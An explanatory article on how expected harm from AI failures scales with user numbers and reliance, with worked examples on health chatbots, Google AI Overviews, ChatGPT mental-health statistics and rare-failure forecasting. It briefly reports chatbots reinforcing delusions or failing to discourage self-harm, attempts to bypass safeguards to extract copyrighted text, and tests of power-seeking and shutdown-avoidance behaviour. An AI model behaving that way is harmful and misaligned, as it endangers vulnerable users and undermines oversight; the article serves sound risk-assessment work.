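# How the harm from AI failures grows with user numbers and reliance, and how to set rollout limits accordingly

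## The quantities that decide expected harm

Expected harm is the average damage that a system's mistakes cause over a period such as a week. It depends equally on how often the system errs, how many people use it, how often they use it, and whether anyone catches its errors in time. Developers can estimate the error rate before release. The other factors depend largely on the users, and their combined effect can change a thousandfold while the model stays the same.

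According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them used a system just once a week, and one use in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 70,000 failures a week. Most of those would hurt nobody, and estimating how many would cause harm requires a few more quantities.

### Terms

A *failure* is one faulty output or action in one use, such as a navigation app sending a driver towards a bridge that closed last month. A *defect* is the underlying flaw, here the out-of-date map, which keeps producing failures for drivers who want that route until somebody corrects it. Engineers have long made this distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service departs from correct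 service, and calls its cause a "fault". A fault can lie dormant, as the old map does until someone wants to cross the river. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system follows its specification but the specification was inadequate. That case matters for chatbots, since nobody can write down in advance the correct answer to every question.

The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a single use produces a failure. If the app gives a bad route once in 5,000 trips, p is 0.0002. *Exposure* is the number of uses in a period, which equals the number of users (N) times the uses per user (u). If 1,000 drivers each plan ten trips a week, the weekly exposure is 10,000 trips.

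Many bad routes do no harm because the driver sees the barrier and turns round. The *harm probability*, h, is the probability that a failure leads to harm because nobody catches it in time. It depends on the driver and the street lighting as well as the app. *Severity*, s, is the average loss when a failure leads to harm. The loss in a given case might be a missed flight or a car in the river.

*Reliance depth* is how much people depend on a system, which includes how often they use it, how high the stakes are, how they check it and what alternatives they have. An ambulance driver who is new to the city and has no other map relies on the app more deeply than a resident who glances at it out of habit. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. A self-driving car that takes a turn has far more autonomy than an app that suggests one. *Quantifying Automation Risk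 in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits autonomy into who decides, who can override and how fast anyone detects a failure. Neither reliance depth nor autonomy needs its own symbol, because both affect expected harm through the other quantities. Deeper reliance tends to raise u and h, and it raises s when people use the system for weightier matters. Autonomy mostly raises h.

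### The formula

Put together, the quantities give:

expected harm per period = N × u × p × h × s

The first two factors count the uses, and the last three give the expected loss from one use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, derives the per-use part from the rules of conditional probability. Each factor takes the earlier ones as given, so an estimate of h has to come from cases in which the system failed. Dividing harms by all uses gives a figure that already includes p, and multiplying that figure by p would count it twice.

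Multiplying the expected harm per use by the number of uses gives the correct expected total even when failures cluster, because expected losses add up whether or not the events are independent. Clustering changes the spread around that average. An expected 100 harms a week could mean roughly 100 every week, or 51 weeks with none and one with 5,200. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate stress scenario wherever the consequences could be severe, even when the expected loss is small.

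*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses a similar formula to convert a benchmark score into an expected yearly cost of copyright liability. Its hypothetical platform has 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, or about 3.65 million queries a year. Roughly one query in a hundred tries to bypass the model's safeguards and extract copyrighted text, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and one success in a thousand leads to legal liability. At about $31,600 per award, the expected cost is around $10,000 a year.

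The paper presents these as order-of-magnitude guesses. The last of them, $31,600, is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, and those awards range from a few hundred dollars to nearly $3 million. The formula needs the average, which is far higher than the midpoint because of rare large awards. If the awards follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale), the average, and therefore the expected bill, is more than ten times as high. Estimates of s that start from a typical case will tend to be too low for the same reason.

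The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure probability under three definitions, using 9,000 responses per model to 90 test prompts. The narrowest definition covers only harmful output, the next adds failures to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Google's Gemma almost never did. Counting gibberish therefore adds about 61,000 failures per million such queries for GPT-OSS and hardly any for Gemma.

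The formula doesn't cover all harm. Srivastava separates out harm from a system that behaves as intended and harm from a user who misuses it. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. People had asked for those images, so the formula covers them only if granting such a request counts as a failure. A deployer has to decide whether it does before measuring p.

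### A health chatbot at three sizes

A hypothetical chatbot gives health advice and fails once in 10,000 uses. A harm here is an injury that follows from bad advice, and s equals one, so the result is a number of injuries.

| | Small release | Large release | Large release, deeper reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Uses per user per week (u) | 10 | 10 | 30 |
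| Uses per week | 100,000 | 100 million | 300 million |
| Failures per week at p = 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Harm probability (h) | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Expected harms per week | 0.1 | 100 | 1,500 |

The small release causes about one injury every ten weeks. Growth in users multiplies that by 1,000. Deeper reliance multiplies it by another 15, because people ask three times as many questions and miss five times as large a share of the failures. A test that measured only p would give the same result in all three columns.

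Ten million users is a modest figure for such a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced a feature that lets US users connect their medical records to the chatbot. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on conversations shared voluntarily by a panel of Americans, found that health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten.

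The values of h are invented, and real ones are hard to find. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked what they read and 30 followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites. These differences move h in opposite directions, because users who check less miss more errors, but users who follow less of the advice act on fewer of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a deployer should not assume most users will check.

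The formula also helps interpret public counts of AI incidents. Booth reports that entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories about AI mishaps, rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. Systems may have become worse, or people may have used them more. An editor of the database attributes part of the rise to closer media attention. Without a figure for exposure, readers cannot use the count to separate these explanations.

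### Isolated failures and defects

An isolated mistake by a popular AI system does no more harm than the same mistake by an obscure one. A user who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice suffers the same injury whether ten thousand or ten million other people use the chatbot.

A defect does more harm as the user base grows because it causes more failures. Its total harm is the harm per period times the number of periods until someone fixes it. Suppose one defect, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, causes all of the chatbot's failures, and the company takes eight weeks to find and fix it. The expected total is 0.8 injuries in the small release, 800 in the large one and 12,000 in the large one with deeper reliance. Severity grows with the number of users only when it means the total harm from a defect. The severity of each failure, s, stays the same.

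Assuming a fixed delay probably overstates the effect, since heavy use also reveals defects sooner. Suppose the company notices the problem after five injuries and then needs one week to repair it. The small release takes about 50 weeks to reach the fifth injury, and the total is about 5.1 injuries. The large release reaches the fifth injury in under nine hours and adds 100 more during the repair, for a total of 105. A thousandfold increase in users therefore raises the harm about twentyfold. If deeper reliance then multiplies the injury rate by 15, the total rises almost as much, from 105 to about 1,505, because nearly all the harm occurs during the repair. The calculation also assumes that injured users report what happened and that someone at the company connects the reports.

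### Scale as "more" and scale as "different"

So far, growth has meant that more uses bring more of the same harm. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the legal scholars McKenna and Hartzog (2026) call this "scale is more". The effects in this category stay the same in kind, but they need not grow in proportion to scale. McKenna and Hartzog cite Paul Ohm's argument that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as one with ten million.

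McKenna and Hartzog contrast scale as "more" with "scale is different", where new kinds of effect appear beyond some level of activity. In their clearest example, vaccination, herd immunity protects a population once enough people have had the vaccine, but a population at 80% of the required level does not have 80% of the protection. The five-factor formula handles only scale as "more". McKenna and Hartzog describe four ways in which scale can change the problem itself, and each causes difficulty for a different part of the formula.

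Scale can change who is affected, because a company can find patterns in its users' data and apply them to people who never gave it any data. In such cases, N, the number of users, is the wrong count of the people at risk.

Scale can also create problems that do not exist in small numbers. McKenna and Hartzog use an example from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in which an employer who rejects applicants for arbitrary reasons does limited damage because the next employer will be arbitrary in some other way. If every employer adopts the same algorithm, they all reject the same applicants, and an estimate of s for a single rejection does not include that harm.

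Scale can overturn an earlier judgement about whether benefits outweigh harms. Manipulative interface designs, such as a cancel button that is hard to find, briefly annoy each user, but together they may make people distrust everything online. An analyst who set s to zero for a single case would calculate zero expected harm for any number of users. Simon Mylius, a researcher Booth interviewed, makes a similar point about privacy and misinformation, where single incidents are easy to miss but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

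Finally, scale can change which remedies work. Private lawsuits may deal with a few deceptive statements, but they don't work against automated misinformation. In the running example, a nurse could phone the users involved in ten failures a week, but no clinic could do that for 30,000. Growth also makes other remedies workable. Regulators required quiet electric cars to make an artificial engine noise, which helps only once there are enough of these cars for pedestrians to learn what the sound means.

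McKenna and Hartzog warn that these points do not always justify more regulation. Rare behaviour can be dangerous because people don't expect it, and they may adapt once it becomes normal. For example, electric cars surprised pedestrians who had learned to listen for engines, but if all cars were electric, people would probably stop relying on their ears. Yet McKenna and Hartzog also think that possible new kinds of harm favour precaution, since a society may depend too heavily on a technology to withdraw it by the time the harm is plain. How cautious a given release should be seems to depend on whether users adapt and whether the operator can reverse the step. It is doubtful that the health chatbot's users would adapt, because familiarity in that example made people check less.

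### Benefits grow too

Benefits also grow with use. Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications in healthcare, research and education. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. This is weak evidence of better health, since people may also find a convincing wrong answer helpful, but an account of the harms from 300 million uses would be incomplete without the benefits.

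If each use brings some average benefit, N × u multiplies the benefits as well as the harms, so growth in users alone cannot turn a worthwhile system into a harmful one. In the running example, the small and large releases both cause one injury per million uses, and the rate rises to five per million only when checking falls. The comparison also needs a baseline, and Srivastava uses what would have happened without the system. Measured this way, the loss can be negative if people would otherwise have followed worse advice.

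User numbers still matter because they change which precautions are worth paying for. McKenna and Hartzog recall the Hand formula, which American courts use for negligence and under which a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the loss times its size. Suppose that an extra round of testing costs $200,000 and would halve the chatbot's failure rate, and that each injury is valued at $10,000. In a year the testing would prevent 2.6 injuries in the small release, worth $26,000, and 2,600 in the large one, worth $26 million. A company could therefore reasonably skip the testing only for the small release. A deployer can also set a harm budget, the most expected harm per period that it will accept, before deciding how many people to let in.

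## Counting exposure and converting a failure rate into people harmed

To check whether a planned release would exceed its harm budget, a deployer has to convert the failure rate measured in testing into a number of people harmed. The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a unit, such as a user, a conversation, a message or an action that the system takes. The rate and the count must both use it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend first writing out a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For the health chatbot, one such question is how many users' questions about medicine doses lead to an injury each week.
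2. Count the uses in which the failure could occur. A chatbot cannot give a wrong dose to someone who asks about sleep. If 1% of the large release's 100 million weekly uses concern doses, the count is one million.
3. Apply a rate measured on similar uses. If the chatbot gets one dose question in 100 wrong, it fails 10,000 times a week. Spread over all uses, that is the familiar rate of one in 10,000, and either pairing gives the right total. Multiplying one in 100 by all 100 million uses gives a million failures, a hundred times too many. The 10,000 failures lead to 100 injuries, as before.
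4. Subtract what would have happened anyway. If the same people would have suffered 40 injuries by following other advice, the chatbot adds 60.
5. State the uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues attach an "uncertainty factor" to each estimate. A factor of two on the 10,000 failures means that the true number probably lies between 5,000 and 20,000. Where experts' plausible range spans more than a hundredfold, they give no estimate at all.

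### Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 the New York Times published an analysis of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches at the Times's request, according to *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the article. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3. Since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article concluded that Google "provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour".

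Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be 51 million wrong overviews an hour, but many searches don't produce one. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do, which gives 225 billion wrong overviews a year instead of 450 billion.

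Half is at the high end of the measured shares of Google searches that show an AI summary. Pew Research Center found summaries on 18% of the real searches it recorded in March 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts the share at 13.7%, while *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports 51.5% for the queries it describes as most representative of real users. By July 2026, two web-traffic firms had measured 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Google has clearly expanded the feature, but the share also depends heavily on which queries are tested. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions produced an overview, against 9.5% of the others. The overall 13.7% implies that only about 8% of the queries were questions. If half had been, the overall share would have been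 37% at the same rates.

The table shows the number of wrong overviews per hour for several of these shares. The second error rate, 3%, is an invented figure for searches easier than Oumi's.

| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong per hour at 9% | Wrong per hour at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 43% | 22 million | 7 million |
| 18% | 9 million | 3 million |
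| 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |

The 9% figure probably overstates the error rate for ordinary searches. Oumi took its questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a pre-screening. A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because the benchmark includes wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for.

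Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a fact-checked subset that Google prefers. This only partly answers the complaint about wrong answers, since three points is a third of a 9% error rate. It doesn't answer the complaint about unusual questions, because the subset comes from the same hard benchmark. In Oumi's favour, overviews appear mostly on questions, so a test made of questions is more like the searches that produce overviews than like searches in general.

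Webb explains that the 91% comes from only the 1,609 queries for which Oumi could collect both an overview and the passages it cited, sometimes after several attempts. Chance alone would move a result from that many queries by about 1.4 points either way. A larger worry is that the missing queries may differ from the rest. On the 158 queries that worked in both rounds, the error rate fell from 11% to 6%, although 158 is too few to distinguish 6% from 9%. An AI model also marked the answers. If it wrongly marked 2% of the correct answers as errors, nearly two of the nine points of error would come from marking mistakes.

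Testing the model alone would have overstated the error rate of AI Overviews. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, but the company says that overviews do better because they search the web first. The rate also goes out of date as models are replaced. Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 3 as Google's most capable model in May 2026, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

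Even a perfect count of wrong overviews would not measure how many people they harm. One error in Oumi's test dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, which is unlikely to injure anyone. If one wrong overview in a million does harm, 225 billion a year cause 225,000 harms, but if the rate is one in a billion, they cause 225. Nobody has measured this probability, but few users seem to check the answers. Chandler cites a Pew finding that users clicked a link inside the overview in only 1% of visits. Clicking may not help much, since Webb reports that only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited.

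The Decoder raises the question of whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which Oumi didn't test. David Bader, a data scientist interviewed by The Deep View, argued that people should worry more about the scale of the errors than the accuracy rate, but errors from ordinary results would multiply too. Suppose Google shows overviews on half of searches. Overviews with a 9% error rate would then add 100 billion errors a year if ordinary results would have misled people 5% of the time, but would prevent 75 billion if that rate were 12%.

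An analyst might reasonably assume an overview share of 25% for early 2026 and an error rate of 5%, each with an uncertainty factor of two. The central estimate is then about 62 billion wrong overviews a year, or seven million an hour. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined factor is the exponential of √((ln 2)² + (ln 2)²), or about 2.7, rather than four, because both guesses are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. The range is then roughly 23 to 170 billion a year, before any allowance for harm or the baseline. The Decoder's phrase "millions of wrong answers every hour" is a safer summary than tens of millions.

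### ChatGPT users in distress

The failure rate was in doubt in the Google case. OpenAI's best-known figures on mental health measure how many users show signs of distress, not how often the model fails. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sign and results for an updated version of GPT-5. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg.

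| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Heightened emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.15% |
| People, at 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| People, at 1.2 billion users | 840,000 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) | 0.03% |
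| Acceptable responses in hard tests, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Estimated fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The third row assumes that the 2025 percentages still hold. Papers from the second half of 2026, such as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), still rely on them, although OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. The columns cannot be added together, because one person can show several signs. The weekly figures also cannot be converted into yearly ones. A weekly figure of 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania could mean anything from 560,000 people a year, if they were the same people every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week. Counting users also misses how often each person uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds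 that people use it more often over time, so exposure grows faster than the number of users.

Many of these people may have received a good response. To count the failures, we need the share of conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly, but OpenAI published only the relative fall in that share. A 65% fall could be a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The test scores can't be used to estimate the share, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and says that the error rates do not represent average use.

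The improvement was larger in tests than in real use. In the psychosis and mania tests, unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while in real traffic they fell by 65%. The standard for an unacceptable response is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Independent tests have the same limitation. In August 2026 Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from various companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for some older ones. This is good evidence that models have improved, but Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so multiplying 36% by 560,000 people would be a mistake. Transluce also released data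 on how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which could help others weight such tests towards ordinary use.

Mengesha and colleagues attempted the full calculation for the United States. They estimated that the number of conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, but their number grew by two thirds.

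The levels are probably much too high, because the response rates come from OpenAI's hard conversations. The direction is more credible, since a constant bias would cancel out when comparing two years. However, the gap between 89% and 65% suggests that the bias may not be constant. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trends are too close to flat to determine their direction.

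### What would have happened anyway

Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. The right baseline to subtract is the share of similar people who would show the same signs in the same week without ChatGPT. If that share were 0.06%, the excess would be 80,000 of the 560,000 people. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites an estimate that 23.4% of US adults had a mental illness in the past year, but that figure is too broad to use as the baseline because it covers every kind of mental illness and a whole year rather than a week.

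An excess would still not prove that the chatbot caused the distress, since distressed people may be more likely to use it. EMARKETER also cites a survey of 499 US adults with mental health conditions who had used language models, about half of whom used them for support. A shortfall would be equally hard to interpret, because the people who are worst off may stop using the chatbot. Comparing similar groups who gain access at different times would be much more informative.

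Clinical records provide better evidence about cause. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. For the 18, only the worsening counts as harm, so s should be smaller. Most of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people in the early phase may be especially vulnerable. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot establish causation, and it probably misses patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots.

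### False positives

A count of rare events also depends on the detector. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the worrying conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

Suppose that 0.02% of 800 million users, or 160,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 144,000 people correctly and about 400,000 incorrectly. Together they make up 0.068% of users, almost exactly OpenAI's published share, yet nearly three in four are false positives. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's detector may be far better. But even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.05% of unaffected people can produce mostly false positives, because unaffected people far outnumber affected ones.

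An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

With 0.07% of users flagged and a detection rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 0.03% implies about 356,000 real cases, while a rate of 0.06% implies about 89,000. A difference of three users in 10,000 changes the estimate fourfold, so the false positive rate needs very precise measurement. If OpenAI's detector instead found only half of the real cases and flagged no one wrongly, the true number would be about 1.1 million.

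Detection systems can miss cases in practice. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI answered that activation can take hours and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The missing alerts don't show that the prevalence figures are too low, because a system that alerts parents may require stronger evidence than one that produces statistics.

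### Common errors

The most common mistake is using the wrong denominator. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) took the 91% score on OpenAI's hard suicide tests to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. Applying that rate to 1.2 million people would give an unsupported figure of 108,000 missed referrals a week.

Journal articles make such mistakes too. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review, gives 2.4 billion messages as ChatGPT's weekly total and then counts 2.4 million of them as showing signs of psychosis or mania. At OpenAI's rate of 0.01%, the count should be 240,000. The total is also suspect, because it implies fewer than three messages per user per week. It looks more like a daily figure. Bergson and colleagues write that their 28 patients, 0.013% of all mental health patients in their study, are in line with OpenAI's 0.07%,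 but the two percentages aren't comparable. Bergson and colleagues divided documented cases of worsening by all mental health patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI divided possible signs of illness, whatever the cause, by all users in one week.

Another mistake is to treat prevalence as causation. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count chatbot-related self-harm in the AI Incident Database, and got two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the model had counted those users as harmed. Collections of individual reports can be misread in a similar way. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 32.4% of 185 reports of harm mentioned previous mental illness. This is not strong evidence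 of a risk factor, because 23.4% of US adults had a mental illness in the past year alone. Previous psychosis, at 5.9%, is a better clue because it is much rarer in the population.

Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), but just under 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their estimate treats all conversations alike, although most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers.

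The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 9.5 million of the health chatbot's 10 million users each ask five questions a week and are harmed by 0.5% of the failures they encounter. The other 500,000 each ask 105 questions a week and are harmed by 10.5% of failures. The average user still asks ten questions a week, and the average harm probability across users is still 1%, so the formula still gives 100 injuries a week. Calculating each group separately gives about 575, with 24 among the light users and 551 among the heavy ones. The formula underestimates the harm because heavy users experience more than half of the failures and are also the least likely to catch them. A deployer who cannot measure every group should at least calculate the harm to the heaviest users separately.

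## Estimating failures too rare for pre-release tests to show

The calculations so far assume a known failure rate, but developers often don't have one for the most serious failures, because those failures never happened in testing. They can still use a clean test result to estimate an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and the tests are independent and representative of real use. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

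(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and this shortcut the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A single failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

If the health chatbot passes 3,000 tests without giving dangerous advice, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. At 100 million uses a week, that could mean up to 100,000 failures a week. At the assumed rate of one failure in 10,000 uses, the chatbot would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time. To lower the bound to ten failures a week, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without a failure. A deployer can also use the bound to calculate a cap on users.

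Rare failures become likely when a system answers enough queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers a million queries a day and produces a harmful answer once in a million. It will average one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, on a given day and 99.9% over a week. A 3,000-query test would have a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem.

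### Forecasting from near misses

Most tests record only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures how close the model came to failing, and uses the queries that came closest to causing a failure to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The method has five steps.

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Chatbots answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a tester can ask it many times and count. A question that gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts will look safe if the tester asks it once.
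2. Define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. With 1,000 test queries, the highest value is roughly Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is roughly Q(100).
3. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, but on a scale that makes the next step possible.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory (the statistics of record highs and lows) suggests that ln S ≈ aψ + b for the highest scores, where a and b are constants.
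5. Extend the line. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion in step 3 turns that score back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests the health chatbot with 1,000 questions. The riskiest question has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and the tenth riskiest has one in 10,000. A line through just these two points implies that −ln p falls by a quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

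| Number of questions (n) | −ln p | Elicitation probability Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 100 million | 1.64 | 19% |

According to this forecast, a week's 100 million questions would include one that gets dangerous advice about one in five times it is asked. Anthropic's research summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

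Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast for it is Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

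Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is risky, as in the one-in-a-million example. It is useful when one failure would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how many failures to expect. It is above 99% whether the expected number is five or 5,000. To estimate expected harm, a deployer needs the failure rate, which is the average elicitation probability across all queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

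The main experiments tested whether people could obtain dangerous technical information from four Claude models. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, so Jones and colleagues could make forecasts from a small sample and check them against a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

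They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary queries largely determine that curve's shape, but the forecast is about the extreme ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
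| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Average error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size would rarely change a decision. In absolute terms, the average error in worst-query risk was below two percentage points. The lower share of underestimates matters more for a release decision, since an underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

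Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which needs little compute, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated harm. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

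In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Going from 1,000 test questions to the health chatbot's 100 million a week requires a factor of 100,000, so the last row of the chatbot table is well beyond the range they checked.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced part of the error to a bias towards forecasts that are too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that. The fitted scores therefore appear to climb faster than they really do. This probably helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. In an abstract of the work under an earlier title, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum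 call this bias "the safety-favorable direction", but they warn against using it as a safety margin because its size varies.

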